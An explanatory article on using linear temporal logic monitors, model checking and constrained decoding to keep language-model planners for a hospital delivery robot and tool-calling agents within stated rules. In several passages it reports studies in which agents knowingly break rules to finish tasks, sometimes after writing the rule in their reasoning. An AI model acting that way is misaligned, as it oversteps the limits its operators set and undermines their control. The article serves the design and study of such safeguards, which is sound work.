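# Linear temporal logic as a safety layer for language-model planners: what it can express, what it guarantees, and what its specifications cost

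## What is linear temporal logic, and what does it add to a language-model planner?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how conditions must hold over a sequence of moments. A formula can require that a robot stay out of a room until it has scanned a badge, and a short program can test whether a given sequence of events meets the formula. Computer scientists have used LTL since the late 1970s to check software and hardware. Since 2023, some have also placed LTL rules around planners built on language models, for robots and for software agents that call tools, so that a program, not the model, determines whether a step is allowed.

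### The planner as a loop

A language-model planner works in a loop. The model receives a text containing a goal ("bring the antibiotics to the ward"), a description of the current state and usually a list of available actions. It writes one action. The surrounding software matches that text to something the robot or computer can do, carries it out, adds the action and its result to the text, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes that it is done.

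Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) built a loop of this kind for household tasks in *Plug in the Safety Chip* and attached LTL rules to it. Software agents use the same loop, but their actions are tool calls, such as a database query or a payment. In both cases the loop produces a plan, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools, each paired with the state just before it.

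The example from here on is a robot that delivers drugs in a hospital, one of the jobs Yang and colleagues had in mind. It has three rules. It may not enter the ward before scanning its badge. It must later deliver every medicine it picks up. It must stop at the next step after a spill.

### Why a rule in the prompt gives no guarantee

Pasting these three sentences into the prompt helps, often a lot, but it only makes some actions more likely and others less likely. If the model still generates a forbidden action, nothing in the bare loop stops the motors from carrying it out. Dantas and colleagues attribute the problem to models producing plans by statistical pattern matching rather than sound inference, so a fluent plan can still put fetching the data before logging in.

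Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a planner in a simulated home, with and without LTL enforcement. With no rules in the prompt, 30–38% of runs were safe. Adding rules to the prompt raised this to only 54–62%, even when experts had worded them. When the same rules were written as expert-checked LTL formulas and enforced from outside the model, all runs were safe. On a real robot, the prompt-only version followed its rules in 75% of runs when it had fewer than five rules, and in none when it had more than five.

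GPT-4 is out of date, so recent results matter more. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in 97 office scenarios where the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. When the user stated the rule in the instruction, the models broke it in 4.7% of runs on average, and in 8.5% when the software kept pressing the agent to finish. When the rule was instead in an internal document that the task pointed to, the figures were 32.2% and 43.6%. Ignorance of the rule explains very few of these violations. Under pressure to finish, 98.3% of the document-rule violations came from agents that had the rule's text in context before they first used a work tool. A judge model examined 98 of these runs and found that the agent had written the rule in its reasoning in 87 of them.

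These scenarios force a conflict between rule and task, so the rates probably overstate how often models break rules in ordinary use. The rates also vary enormously between models. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Some hospitals might accept 1%, but that is a measured rate, and someone would have to measure it again for every new model and kind of task.

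Language models are less likely to follow every rule as the number of rules grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, each of which a program could check. By 80 rules, no model produced an essay that kept all of them. A model can fail this test while still keeping most of the rules, since one that kept each rule 97% of the time, independently, would keep all 80 only about 9% of the time. Most of the rules also concerned including or avoiding certain words, which is very different from controlling a robot. Better prompts can recover some of the lost compliance. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brings joint compliance back to 90–100%.

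Rules about order add another difficulty because the model has to keep track of what happened many steps ago. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) reminded their agents of the rules at every step, and the agents still violated them. However, the researchers had deliberately avoided models so strong that violations would be rare. They also tested whether models could recognize patterns in finished records of events, which is trivial for a program. When asked whether A had occurred with B somewhere after it, smaller models began to make mistakes once about ten steps separated the two events, and ended up close to guessing. Frontier models handled this simple pattern at gaps of up to 1,000 steps but did worse on a more deeply nested one.

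The last kind of failure occurs when a model lacks the facts it needs to apply a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's policy to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 286 of 300 to 122 of 300. The experimenters had withheld facts that an agent would need to apply the policy. No wording can help a model keep a rule about badge scans if it cannot find out whether anyone has scanned a badge. A rule outside the prompt needs the same facts, and LTL represents them explicitly as propositions.

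### Pnueli's proposal

LTL began as a tool for proving programs correct. Until the 1970s, people usually defined a program's correctness by the output it should produce when it finished. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that this definition doesn't cover programs such as operating systems, which are meant to run indefinitely. Their correctness depends on how they behave over time. For example, whenever a request arrives, the system must eventually grant it.

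Pnueli's logic had only two temporal operators, F ("at some point from now on") and G ("at every point from now on"). They were enough to write G(p → F q), "whenever p, eventually q", which is the form of the robot's delivery rule. Pnueli listed "Robot driving programs" among the systems his framework covered. Three years later, *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980) added the operator "until", which made the language expressively complete, meaning roughly that it could state anything first-order logic can state about the order of moments. For precedence rules like the badge rule, Manna and Pnueli used a weaker version of "until" in *Proving Precedence Properties*. They called it "unless", but most authors now call it "weak until" and write it W.

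### Propositions, labels and traces

An LTL formula never mentions motors or rooms directly. It refers to atomic propositions, basic facts that are either true or false at each step. The hospital robot needs six:

- *ward*: the robot is in the ward
- *badge*: the reader registers the robot's badge
- *pick*: the robot picks up a medicine
- *deliver*: the robot hands a medicine over
- *spill*: a sensor reports a new spill
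- *stop*: the robot stands still for this step

A labelling function determines which of these propositions are true. Alamdari and colleagues define it for language models as a function L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P, which takes the whole history of inputs and outputs and returns the set of propositions from the vocabulary P that hold now. In the simplest case, only the latest input and output matter. The function can be a badge reader, a camera with a classifier, or a second language model that judges whether a chatbot has greeted the customer warmly. Labelling was easy for Yang and colleagues because they could read the positions and states of objects in their simulated home directly from the simulator.

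Applying the labelling function at each step gives a trace, σ = σ₁ σ₂ … σₙ, where each σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. Formulas are true or false only of traces. Besides the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), LTL has the operators below. Their meanings follow De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, with steps counted from 1.

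| Formula | Holds at step i exactly when | In words |
|---|---|---|
| p | p ∈ σᵢ | p is true now |
| X φ | i < n, and φ holds at step i + 1 | next: there is a next step, and φ holds there |
| F φ | φ holds at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n | eventually φ |
| G φ | φ holds at every step j with i ≤ j ≤ n | always φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j | φ until ψ, and ψ does come |
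| φ W ψ | φ U ψ holds, or G φ holds | φ until ψ, or φ to the end if ψ never comes |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1. The only temporal operators needed are X and U, since F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

Some of these terms differ from their everyday English meanings. "Eventually" includes the present, so a medicine that the robot picks up and hands over within one step counts as delivered. "Until" does not require φ to hold at the step where ψ becomes true, so the badge rule allows the robot to scan and enter in the same step. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a robot that never picks anything up satisfies the delivery rule.

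### Why plans need the finite reading

Pnueli's programs ran forever, so the standard meaning of LTL assumes an infinite trace, but plans end. Suppose the robot picks up a medicine and wanders about for five steps. On the infinite reading, it hasn't broken the delivery rule, because it might still deliver at step 6 or at step 6,000. No one can call the rule broken until the plan is over. Finite-trace LTL (LTLf) has the same syntax but evaluates formulas over traces with a last step, as in the table above. Dantas and colleagues adopt it in their definition of a safe plan for this reason.

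Some formulas change meaning when traces are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that G F φ, which means on an infinite trace that φ keeps recurring forever, means on a finite trace only that φ holds at the last step. Someone who writes G F *dock* in LTLf to make a robot return repeatedly to its charger has therefore only required it to finish there. F G φ also means only that φ holds at the last step. Patterns in which one condition triggers another, such as G(ψ → F φ), keep their useful meaning.

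The "next" operator also changes. X φ is false at the last step, whatever φ is, because no step follows. A designer who wants the formula to be true there can write ¬X ¬φ, which holds if φ is true at the next step or if there is no next step.

### The three rules on one trace

In LTL the robot's rules are:

- ¬ward W badge
- G(pick → F deliver)
- G(spill → X stop)

Suppose the robot makes a five-step plan. The right-hand columns show whether each part of the delivery and spill rules holds at each step.

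| Step | What happens | True propositions | F deliver | pick → F deliver | X stop | spill → X stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks up antibiotics in the pharmacy | pick | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | scans its badge at the ward door | badge | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | enters the ward; the camera reports a spill | ward, spill | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | stops | ward, stop | yes | yes | no | yes |
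| 5 | hands over the antibiotics | ward, deliver | yes | yes | no | yes |

The badge rule restricts only the steps before *badge* is first true, which happens at step 2. The only earlier step is step 1, where *ward* is false, so ¬ward U badge holds, which implies that ¬ward W badge holds too. Nothing the robot does after step 2 affects this result.

The delivery rule holds because "pick → F deliver" is true at every step. At step 1, *pick* is true and a delivery follows at step 5. At all other steps, *pick* is false, so the implication is true.

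The spill rule requires "spill → X stop" to hold at every step. *Spill* is true only at step 3, and *stop* is true at step 4, so this rule also holds and the trace satisfies all three rules.

If the plan ended after step 4, it would violate the delivery rule, because no *deliver* would follow the *pick* at step 1. If the camera reported another spill at step 5, the plan would violate the spill rule, because no step would remain in which to stop. The meaning of the labels matters as much as the formula. If *spill* meant "there is liquid on the floor", it would still be true at step 4, so the rule would require another stop at step 5 and the same movements would violate it. The delivery rule, G(pick → F deliver), can hold even if the robot picks up two medicines and delivers only one, because *deliver* does not record which medicine was delivered. To check that every medicine is delivered,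 a hospital needs a separate pair of propositions for each one.

Formulas with the same shapes appear in other tasks. Yang and colleagues gave a robot ten rules at once for the task of putting a book on a shelf. "Don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf" became a formula with W, like the badge rule, and "you have to go to television if you have put book on bookshelf" became G(… → F …), like the delivery rule.

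### Safety and liveness

The badge rule and the delivery rule fail in different ways, and the difference determines what a program running alongside the planner can do about them. A finite beginning of a trace is a *bad prefix* for a rule if no continuation of it satisfies the rule. A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it starts with a bad prefix. It is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the rule. The standard definitions take continuations to be infinite.

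The badge rule is a safety property. If the robot had gone straight from the pharmacy into the ward, its trace would have begun {pick}, {ward}, and the rule would still be broken even if the robot scanned later. A program that has recorded {pick} and can determine that the proposed action leads to {ward} can therefore block the action before the robot moves.

The delivery rule is a liveness property. However the plan begins, the robot could still deliver later, so no single step breaks the rule. The rule-checking program can therefore only block an attempt to end the plan before the robot delivers. In the bookshelf task, the model shelved the book and wrote that it was done. The program rejected the stop because the robot still had to visit the television and take mail to the office table, and the model extended its plan. But "could still deliver" only means that delivery is logically possible.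 The formula allows every conceivable sequence of labels, including ones that cannot happen in the building. If the robot drops the antibiotics down a lift shaft and cannot recover them, the delivery rule still counts as satisfiable.

Many rules mix the two kinds. Written with the strong operator, ¬ward U badge equals (¬ward W badge) ∧ F badge, which is the safety rule plus a duty to scan the badge at some point. A robot that spends its whole shift in the pharmacy and never scans its badge satisfies the version with W but violates the version with U. It is easy to use U by mistake. One of Yang and colleagues' illustrations uses it to translate "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", so a robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone would violate the formula, even though the instruction doesn't require it to move either one.

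The spill rule is a safety property on infinite traces, with {spill} followed by any step without *stop* as a bad prefix. On finite traces it also has an element of liveness. A plan that ends on a spill violates the rule, but adding a stop step would satisfy it, so the plan is not a bad prefix. Replacing X stop with ¬X ¬stop removes the liveness element and makes the rule a safety property on finite traces too. De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is not quite the right word for finite traces, since nothing that an infinite trace could leave open remains open after the last step.

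## How does a monitor stop an unsafe step?

A monitor is a program that runs beside the planner and checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out. It must determine whether the trace satisfies each formula now and whether some continuation could still satisfy it. Compiling each formula into an automaton lets the monitor do both without re-evaluating the whole trace at each step. The simplest monitor would re-evaluate every formula on the whole trace each time, which takes longer as the trace grows and only determines whether the trace satisfies the formula now.

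### From formula to automaton

Every LTLf formula has an automaton with a finite number of states, including one start state and some accepting states. For every state and every possible set of true propositions, exactly one transition leads to a next state. The monitor reads the trace one step at a time and follows the transitions. It is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies the formula.

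The hospital robot's badge rule, ¬ward W badge, needs three states:

- *unscanned* (start, accepting): the robot has neither scanned its badge nor entered the ward
- *scanned* (accepting): the robot scanned its badge no later than it entered
- *broken* (not accepting): the robot entered without scanning

From *unscanned*, a step with *badge* leads to *scanned*, and a step with *ward* but no *badge* leads to *broken*. Any other step keeps the automaton in *unscanned*, and no transition leaves *scanned* or *broken*. The monitor doesn't have to store the trace. After 100 steps in the pharmacy, the automaton is still in the state it started in.

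The delivery rule, G(pick → F deliver), needs two states: *nothing pending* (accepting) and *delivery pending* (not accepting). The spill rule, G(spill → X stop), needs three: *clear* (accepting), *stop due* and *broken*. A monitor can run the three rules' machines side by side or combine them into one. The combined machine has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible states, but a rule is broken in ten of them, and those ten can merge into one, which leaves nine.

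Nine states are easy to handle, but in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Developers normally build the automaton with software such as Spot, an open-source library that also supports finite traces, as *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (2026) describes.

### Rewriting the formula instead

Formula progression does the same job without first building the automaton. It takes a formula and the propositions true at one step, and returns the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The algorithm comes from ordinary planning, where Bacchus and Kabanza used it to speed up a search through sequences of actions (*Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, 2000). Whenever the formula became "false", the program dropped that partial plan and all its continuations.

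In the table, φ′ stands for whatever remains of φ after the step.

| Formula | What remains after the step |
|---|---|
| p | true if p holds at this step, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬φ′ |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ′ ∧ ψ′ |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ′ ∨ ψ′ |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

Weak until (W) follows the same pattern as U. If the robot starts by picking up a medicine, *badge* is false and ¬ward is true, so the badge rule becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬ward W badge)), which simplifies to the original rule. If it then enters the ward, *badge* and ¬ward are both false, so the formula becomes false. If it scans its badge instead, the formula becomes true and the monitor can stop checking it.

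After a pick-up, the delivery rule becomes F deliver ∧ G(pick → F deliver), which means that the robot must deliver at some point and the rule still applies to later pick-ups. After the delivery, the first part becomes true and only the original rule remains. These are the only two formulas the rule produces, and they correspond to the two states of its automaton. To build a whole automaton, a program can progress a formula through every possible set of propositions, then repeat this for each new formula until no more appear. The solver in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) creates only the states it needs. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) proves that the automaton for a progressed formula is never larger than the original formula's.

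This all depends on simplifying the results. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) points out that progressing F a through a step where a holds gives true ∨ (true ∧ F a), which becomes "true" only after simplification. Without simplification, the formulas also keep getting longer.

The end of the trace needs separate treatment. Progression reduces both X stop and ¬X ¬stop to *stop*, but at the last step the first is false and the second is true. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) therefore progress the formula twice at each step, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued, in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*.

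They also compared the speed of the automaton method and progression. One test used large sets of rules mined from records of business processes, with a limit of three minutes for each of 3,637 pairs of formula and trace. The automaton method finished 2,621 pairs and progression finished 3,535. When the automaton method failed, it was usually still building the automaton. On a second set of formulas, from a competition, it was about twice as fast as progression when both finished. Running progression while the automaton was being built, then switching to the automaton, solved the most problems overall.

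Agents that call tools usually have smaller sets of rules, which take very little time to check. ContrAgent, the system in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), uses progression and had a measured overhead of 0.16 milliseconds per tool call.

### Four verdicts

Researchers who check running programs distinguish four verdicts on a rule, each depending on the trace so far and how it could continue.

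| Verdict | Trace so far | Continuations | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | satisfies the rule | all satisfy it | accepting, with only accepting states reachable |
| Currently satisfied | satisfies the rule | at least one violates it | accepting, with a non-accepting state reachable |
| Currently violated | violates the rule | at least one satisfies it | not accepting, with an accepting state reachable |
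| Permanently violated | violates the rule | none satisfies it | not accepting, with no accepting state reachable |

Using the last column, a program can determine in advance which states are reachable from which, and label every state with its verdict. While the robot is running, the monitor only has to look up the label. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues proved that this "colouring" of the automaton is correct in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020).

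While a robot is carrying antibiotics to the ward, the monitor reports the delivery rule as "currently violated", as it does during every successful delivery until the robot arrives. The badge rule never receives this verdict, because breaking it is always permanent. For the delivery rule, the monitor never gives either permanent verdict.

To enforce the rules, a monitor must block any action that would make a rule permanently violated and prevent the session from ending while any rule is currently violated.

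Rules can also become impossible to satisfy together while each can still be satisfied on its own. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a booking system in which a customer who pays must later collect a ticket, and no customer may both cancel and collect a ticket. Suppose a customer pays and then cancels. The payment rule is currently violated, but the customer could still satisfy it by collecting the ticket. The cancellation rule is currently satisfied because the customer hasn't collected the ticket. But no continuation satisfies both rules. A monitor for the combined formula reports a permanent violation at the cancellation, so it could block that step, while separate monitors would let it through.

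Plain progression can miss this conflict too. After the payment and the cancellation, the remaining formula includes both F collect and ¬F collect. Bacchus and Kabanza's simplifications only remove "true" and "false", so the contradiction stays. Winkler and colleagues find it by testing at each step whether any trace could satisfy the remaining formula, but these tests took 62% of their running time on average. Xiao and colleagues accept that their monitor may report some violations late. It also checks each rule separately so that it can identify which one failed. Before deployment, they test whether all the rules can hold together. The booking rules would pass, however, because a customer who pays, collects the ticket and never cancels satisfies both.

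### The hospital robot under a monitor

Suppose a language model controls the hospital robot and has the goal of bringing antibiotics to the ward, but doesn't know the rules. For each action the model proposes, the monitor predicts which propositions would be true if the robot carried it out, then looks up the verdicts. The table lists these verdicts.

| Proposal | True propositions | Badge rule | Delivery rule | Spill rule | Result |
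|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up antibiotics | pick | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied | allowed |
| enter the ward | ward | **permanently violated** | currently violated | currently satisfied | blocked |
| scan badge | badge | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied | allowed |
| enter the ward | ward, spill | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated | allowed |
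| hand over antibiotics | ward, deliver | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | **permanently violated** | blocked |
| stop | ward, stop | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied | allowed |
| end the session | none | permanently satisfied | **currently violated** | currently satisfied | refused |
| hand over antibiotics | ward, deliver | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | allowed |
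| end the session | none | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | accepted |

When the monitor blocks the first attempt to enter the ward, the robot doesn't move. The monitor adds a message to the model's prompt, such as "You cannot enter the ward yet. You must scan your badge first, and you have not done so." The model then proposes scanning the badge, and its second attempt to enter succeeds. Later, the model tries to end the session too early. The monitor blocks this with the message "You picked up a medicine and have not delivered it", and the model completes the delivery. The five actions the robot carries out produce the same trace as the five-step plan in the previous section.

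The monitor couldn't predict the spill, so it allowed the robot to enter on the prediction that only *ward* would be true. The camera detected *spill* once the robot was inside. A monitor therefore uses predicted propositions to decide whether to allow an action, and observed ones to update its state afterwards.

Blocked actions must not count as steps. If the rejected handover counted, it would use up the single step in which the robot must stop after a spill, and the robot would break the rule even though it had stood still. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove rejected calls from the trace.

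### The Safety Chip

Yang and colleagues at Brown University released the Safety Chip in 2023 and presented it at a robotics conference in May 2024. In this system, a language model translates the rules into LTL, an expert checks the translation, and a monitor enforces the rules and explains each rejection to the planner. Later work followed this pattern.

Translation handles one rule at a time. For "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book", it works as follows:

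1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to objects or places, here "coffee machine" and "the book".
2. A program matches each phrase to the known object with the most similar meaning, by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text.
3. GPT-4 translates the sentence with letters in place of the phrases. "Turn on A before picking up B" becomes ¬is_grabbed(B) W is_switchedon(A).
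4. The program puts the objects back into the formula.

The model learns the third step from about twenty examples in its prompt. One of them reverses the order, pairing "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that forbids picking up A before reaching B. The expert, who must know LTL, has to approve every formula to catch mistakes like this. The system then joins the approved formulas with "and" and compiles the result into a single automaton.

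The monitor tracks propositions during an action as well as at its end. Yang and colleagues give an example from the bookshelf task, where one of the ten rules limited the robot to three visits to the hallway. When the robot walked from the bookshelf to the bedside table, it passed a lamp and the hallway, so this one action added seven entries to the trace. Passing through the hallway triggered a rule requiring the robot to visit a statue later, although the model had never mentioned the hallway.

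If an action would make the combined formula permanently violated, the system masks it, removing it from the options for that step. Masking alone gives the planner no information about why the action was rejected, so the planner would probably propose something similar. The system therefore also uses a separate call to GPT-4 to write a short explanation, based on the rules in English, the actions so far, the rejected action, and the propositions before and after it. The system adds this explanation to the planner's prompt and asks for another action.

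GPT-4 doesn't control which actions are allowed, so a poor explanation slows planning but doesn't make it less safe. In the bookshelf task, when the monitor first blocked GPT-4 from finishing, the explanation left out the statue. GPT-4 tried to finish again without sending the robot there, and the monitor blocked it a second time. The monitor had earlier blocked the robot from going to the bedside table before the bookshelf, and from picking up the book before turning on the coffee machine. The final plan had seventeen actions, compared with five in the prompt's example plan.

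Because the planner starts without the rules, it can also discover them one at a time, by proposing steps that break them. In another example, the robot had to enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. The model proposed the bathroom first, then the living room, and only then the bedroom.

### Results in the simulated home

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with one to five rules at a time. The "Four Room" experiment used only rules about the order and number of visits to four rooms. The "Mobile Manipulation" experiment added rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it, and used homes with an average of 105 objects. A run counted as successful if it reached the goal with actions the simulator could execute, and as safe if it never broke a rule.

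| Condition | Four Room: success | Four Room: safety | Mobile Manipulation: success | Mobile Manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in prompt, original wording | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in prompt, expert wording | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

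The 100% safety rates were almost guaranteed once the formulas were correct, because the monitor blocked actions using the same automaton that defined which runs were unsafe, and it took truth values directly from the simulator. The 98% success rates are more informative, because they mean that GPT-4 nearly always found another way to finish after the monitor blocked it. But the tasks made this easier. Every set of rules was compatible with its task, and the prompt contained a correct sequence of actions for the task without the rules.

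When experts didn't check the formulas, success in the Four Room experiment fell from 98% to 76%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to mistranslated rules. Safety also fell but stayed well above the prompt-only results. Rewording the rules in the prompt made little difference, so ambiguous English doesn't explain why the prompt-only planner broke so many of them.

No condition blocked actions without explaining why, so the experiment can't separate the effect of masking on the success rate from that of reprompting with an explanation. Because the prompt-only planner received no feedback when it broke a rule, part of its disadvantage may come from having to get everything right the first time.

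All these results come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The gap between prompting and enforcement may be much smaller with current models.

### Results on a real robot

Yang and colleagues then ran the system on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. They used two tasks with up to ten rules each and ran each task twice. They also tested the prompt-only planner and *Code as Policies*, in which the model writes a complete program for the robot in advance.

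| System | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 53% | 55% |
| Rules in prompt | 98% | 34% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% |

Code as Policies was safe in 70% of runs with fewer than five rules and in 40% of runs with more than five. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Code as Policies because the other two systems had a program that told them which actions were physically possible at each step. The researchers also assumed that the formulas were correct and that there were no mechanical failures. The percentages are rough because there were only two tasks.

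In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. The other two systems attempted it anyway and broke the rules. The Safety Chip detected the conflict between the task and the rules and stopped without entering an unsafe state.

### The same pattern for software agents

Monitors for tool-calling agents work in much the same way, but they don't need a second language model for their messages. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), an agent tries to skip a required check. The system blocks the call and returns an error that lists the available actions, and the agent corrects itself in the next two steps. ContrAgent's messages name the rule and, where possible, the action the agent should take first, for example "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first". Developers can also have ContrAgent redirect a call to a safe alternative or ask a human.

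ContrAgent can prompt the agent before it breaks a rule. If a rule requires a particular tool call immediately after some event, ContrAgent notifies the agent of the requirement as soon as the event occurs. For required actions without a deadline, such as confirming a refund, it sends a reminder at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

Even when the monitor sends a good message, the agent may not act on it. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on healthcare tasks, the agent sometimes received the message and had the chance to try again, but didn't. Dantas and colleagues found that nearly all the enforcement systems they surveyed only block the action, log it or abort the task. One, Agent-C, replaces the offending tool call with a permitted one. None produces a new sequence of steps that satisfies every rule and still reaches the goal, so the language model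 has to find one itself.

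## Where else can the rules act on the planner?

The formulas that a monitor enforces can also be used at other points. A model checker can test a whole plan before the robot leaves the pharmacy, and constrained decoding can keep the language model from writing a forbidden action. Shield synthesis works out in advance which actions remain safe whatever the environment does next. Unlike a monitor, model checking needs a complete plan, constrained decoding needs control over the language model's output, and shield synthesis needs a model of the environment.

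### Checking the whole plan first

Suppose the language model writes the hospital robot's plan as a program with two routes. After picking up the antibiotics, the robot checks the corridor. If it is clear, the robot goes to the ward door, scans its badge, enters and hands them over. If it is blocked, the robot enters the ward directly from the loading bay, without scanning its badge. A monitor would detect the missing scan only when the corridor was blocked. A model checker finds it before the plan runs because it follows every branch.

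The checker works on a model of the plan called a Kripke structure, K = (S, S₀, R, L). S is a finite set of states, S₀ contains the initial states, R contains the possible transitions, and L gives the propositions true in each state. To test the badge rule, the checker combines this structure with the rule's automaton to form a product. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the plan and q is the automaton's state after reading the labels so far. When the plan moves from s to s′, the automaton reads L(s′) and updates q.

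| Route | Pairs the checker reaches |
|---|---|
| corridor clear | (pick up, *unscanned*) → (scan, *scanned*) → (enter, *scanned*) → (hand over, *scanned*) |
| corridor blocked | (pick up, *unscanned*) → (enter by loading bay, *broken*) → (hand over, *broken*) |

The plan fails if the checker finds a reachable pair in which the plan has ended but the automaton is not in an accepting state. The path to that pair is a counterexample that the planner can use to correct the plan. The same search checks liveness, because a route without a handover would end with the delivery rule's automaton in the non-accepting state *delivery pending*. A model checker can therefore establish before execution that every modelled route includes the delivery, while a monitor can only refuse to end a session without a delivery.

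The checker needs the plan in advance because R comes from the plan. But in the usual planner loop, the model doesn't choose its next action until it has read the result of the last one. Assuming that the model might choose any action wouldn't help, because the checker would then find a violation of every rule that some sequence of actions can break.

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs for turning a robot right at an intersection. The researchers converted both into automata and checked them against a safety specification, and one failed. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes a system that lets ordinary users decide how strict each rule is. The system lists the broken rules for the user and the language model, which then writes a new plan.

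The result holds only for the model of the plan, and a mistake in that model can make a bad plan pass. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans from English into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. Each fact became a variable, each action became a set of preconditions and effects, and a counter kept the actions in order. The goal became a formula of the form F goal. To search for a counterexample of a given length, NuSMV can build one large propositional formula that has a solution exactly when such a counterexample exists.

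This procedure classified 95.9% of plans correctly as valid or invalid, not counting the 6.9% for which GPT-5's output had syntax errors. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it was right 99.6% of the time and took a third as long. Translation errors probably explain the difference in accuracy, since some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully matching the original plan. For a robot, engineers could write and test the model of each action once, and the language model would only have to put the actions in order.

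The other limit is the size of the model. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts give about a million possible states, and each additional fact doubles that number. Dantas and colleagues list scalability among the open problems in verifying agents' plans.

### Constraining what the model writes

A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A program with access to these probabilities can set some of them to zero.

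*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses an LTL formula to decide which of the model's options to block as it writes a plan. In the paper's example, the model has written "Goto" and gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. The program advances the formula's automaton as if the robot had gone to A, and finds no path from the new state to an accepting state. It sets A's probability to zero and rescales the rest, so B rises to 0.76 and D to 0.16. The model then samples again and chooses B, which passes the same check.

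The monitor uses the same test for a permanent violation, but this method doesn't have to send the model an explanation, and the model can't propose A again at that step. Every plan the method completes satisfies the formula. However, the method needs the token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide in full. Like a monitor, it must also predict which propositions each action will make true.

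Wu and colleagues tested SELP on 500 drone tasks and 500 tasks in which a robot arm moved blocks, each with one to five constraints. They counted a plan as safe if it satisfied the whole task, including the constraints.

| System | Drone: safe | Drone: planning time | Blocks: safe | Blocks: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rules in prompt | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
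| Automaton search, no language model | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP without fine-tuning | 77.8% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 11.9 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

The comparison with the Safety Chip reflects several differences, because SELP's planner was a small model, Llama 2 7B, that Wu and colleagues had trained on tens of thousands of good plans for each kind of task. Judging by the row without it, constrained decoding alone raised the safety rate by 14 percentage points for the drone and 24 for the blocks, and made the drone's flights about 8% longer. SELP's safety rates probably stayed below 100% because a language model translated the commands into LTL, and some of the formulas chosen by vote from its many candidates were wrong.

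Masking has a weakness that safety rates don't reveal. It keeps any token from which some valid plan is still possible, even if the model would be very unlikely to write that plan. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, therefore multiply each token's probability by an estimate of how likely the finished plan is to satisfy the constraint α:

p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, α) ∝ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) · p(α | x₍≤ₜ₎)

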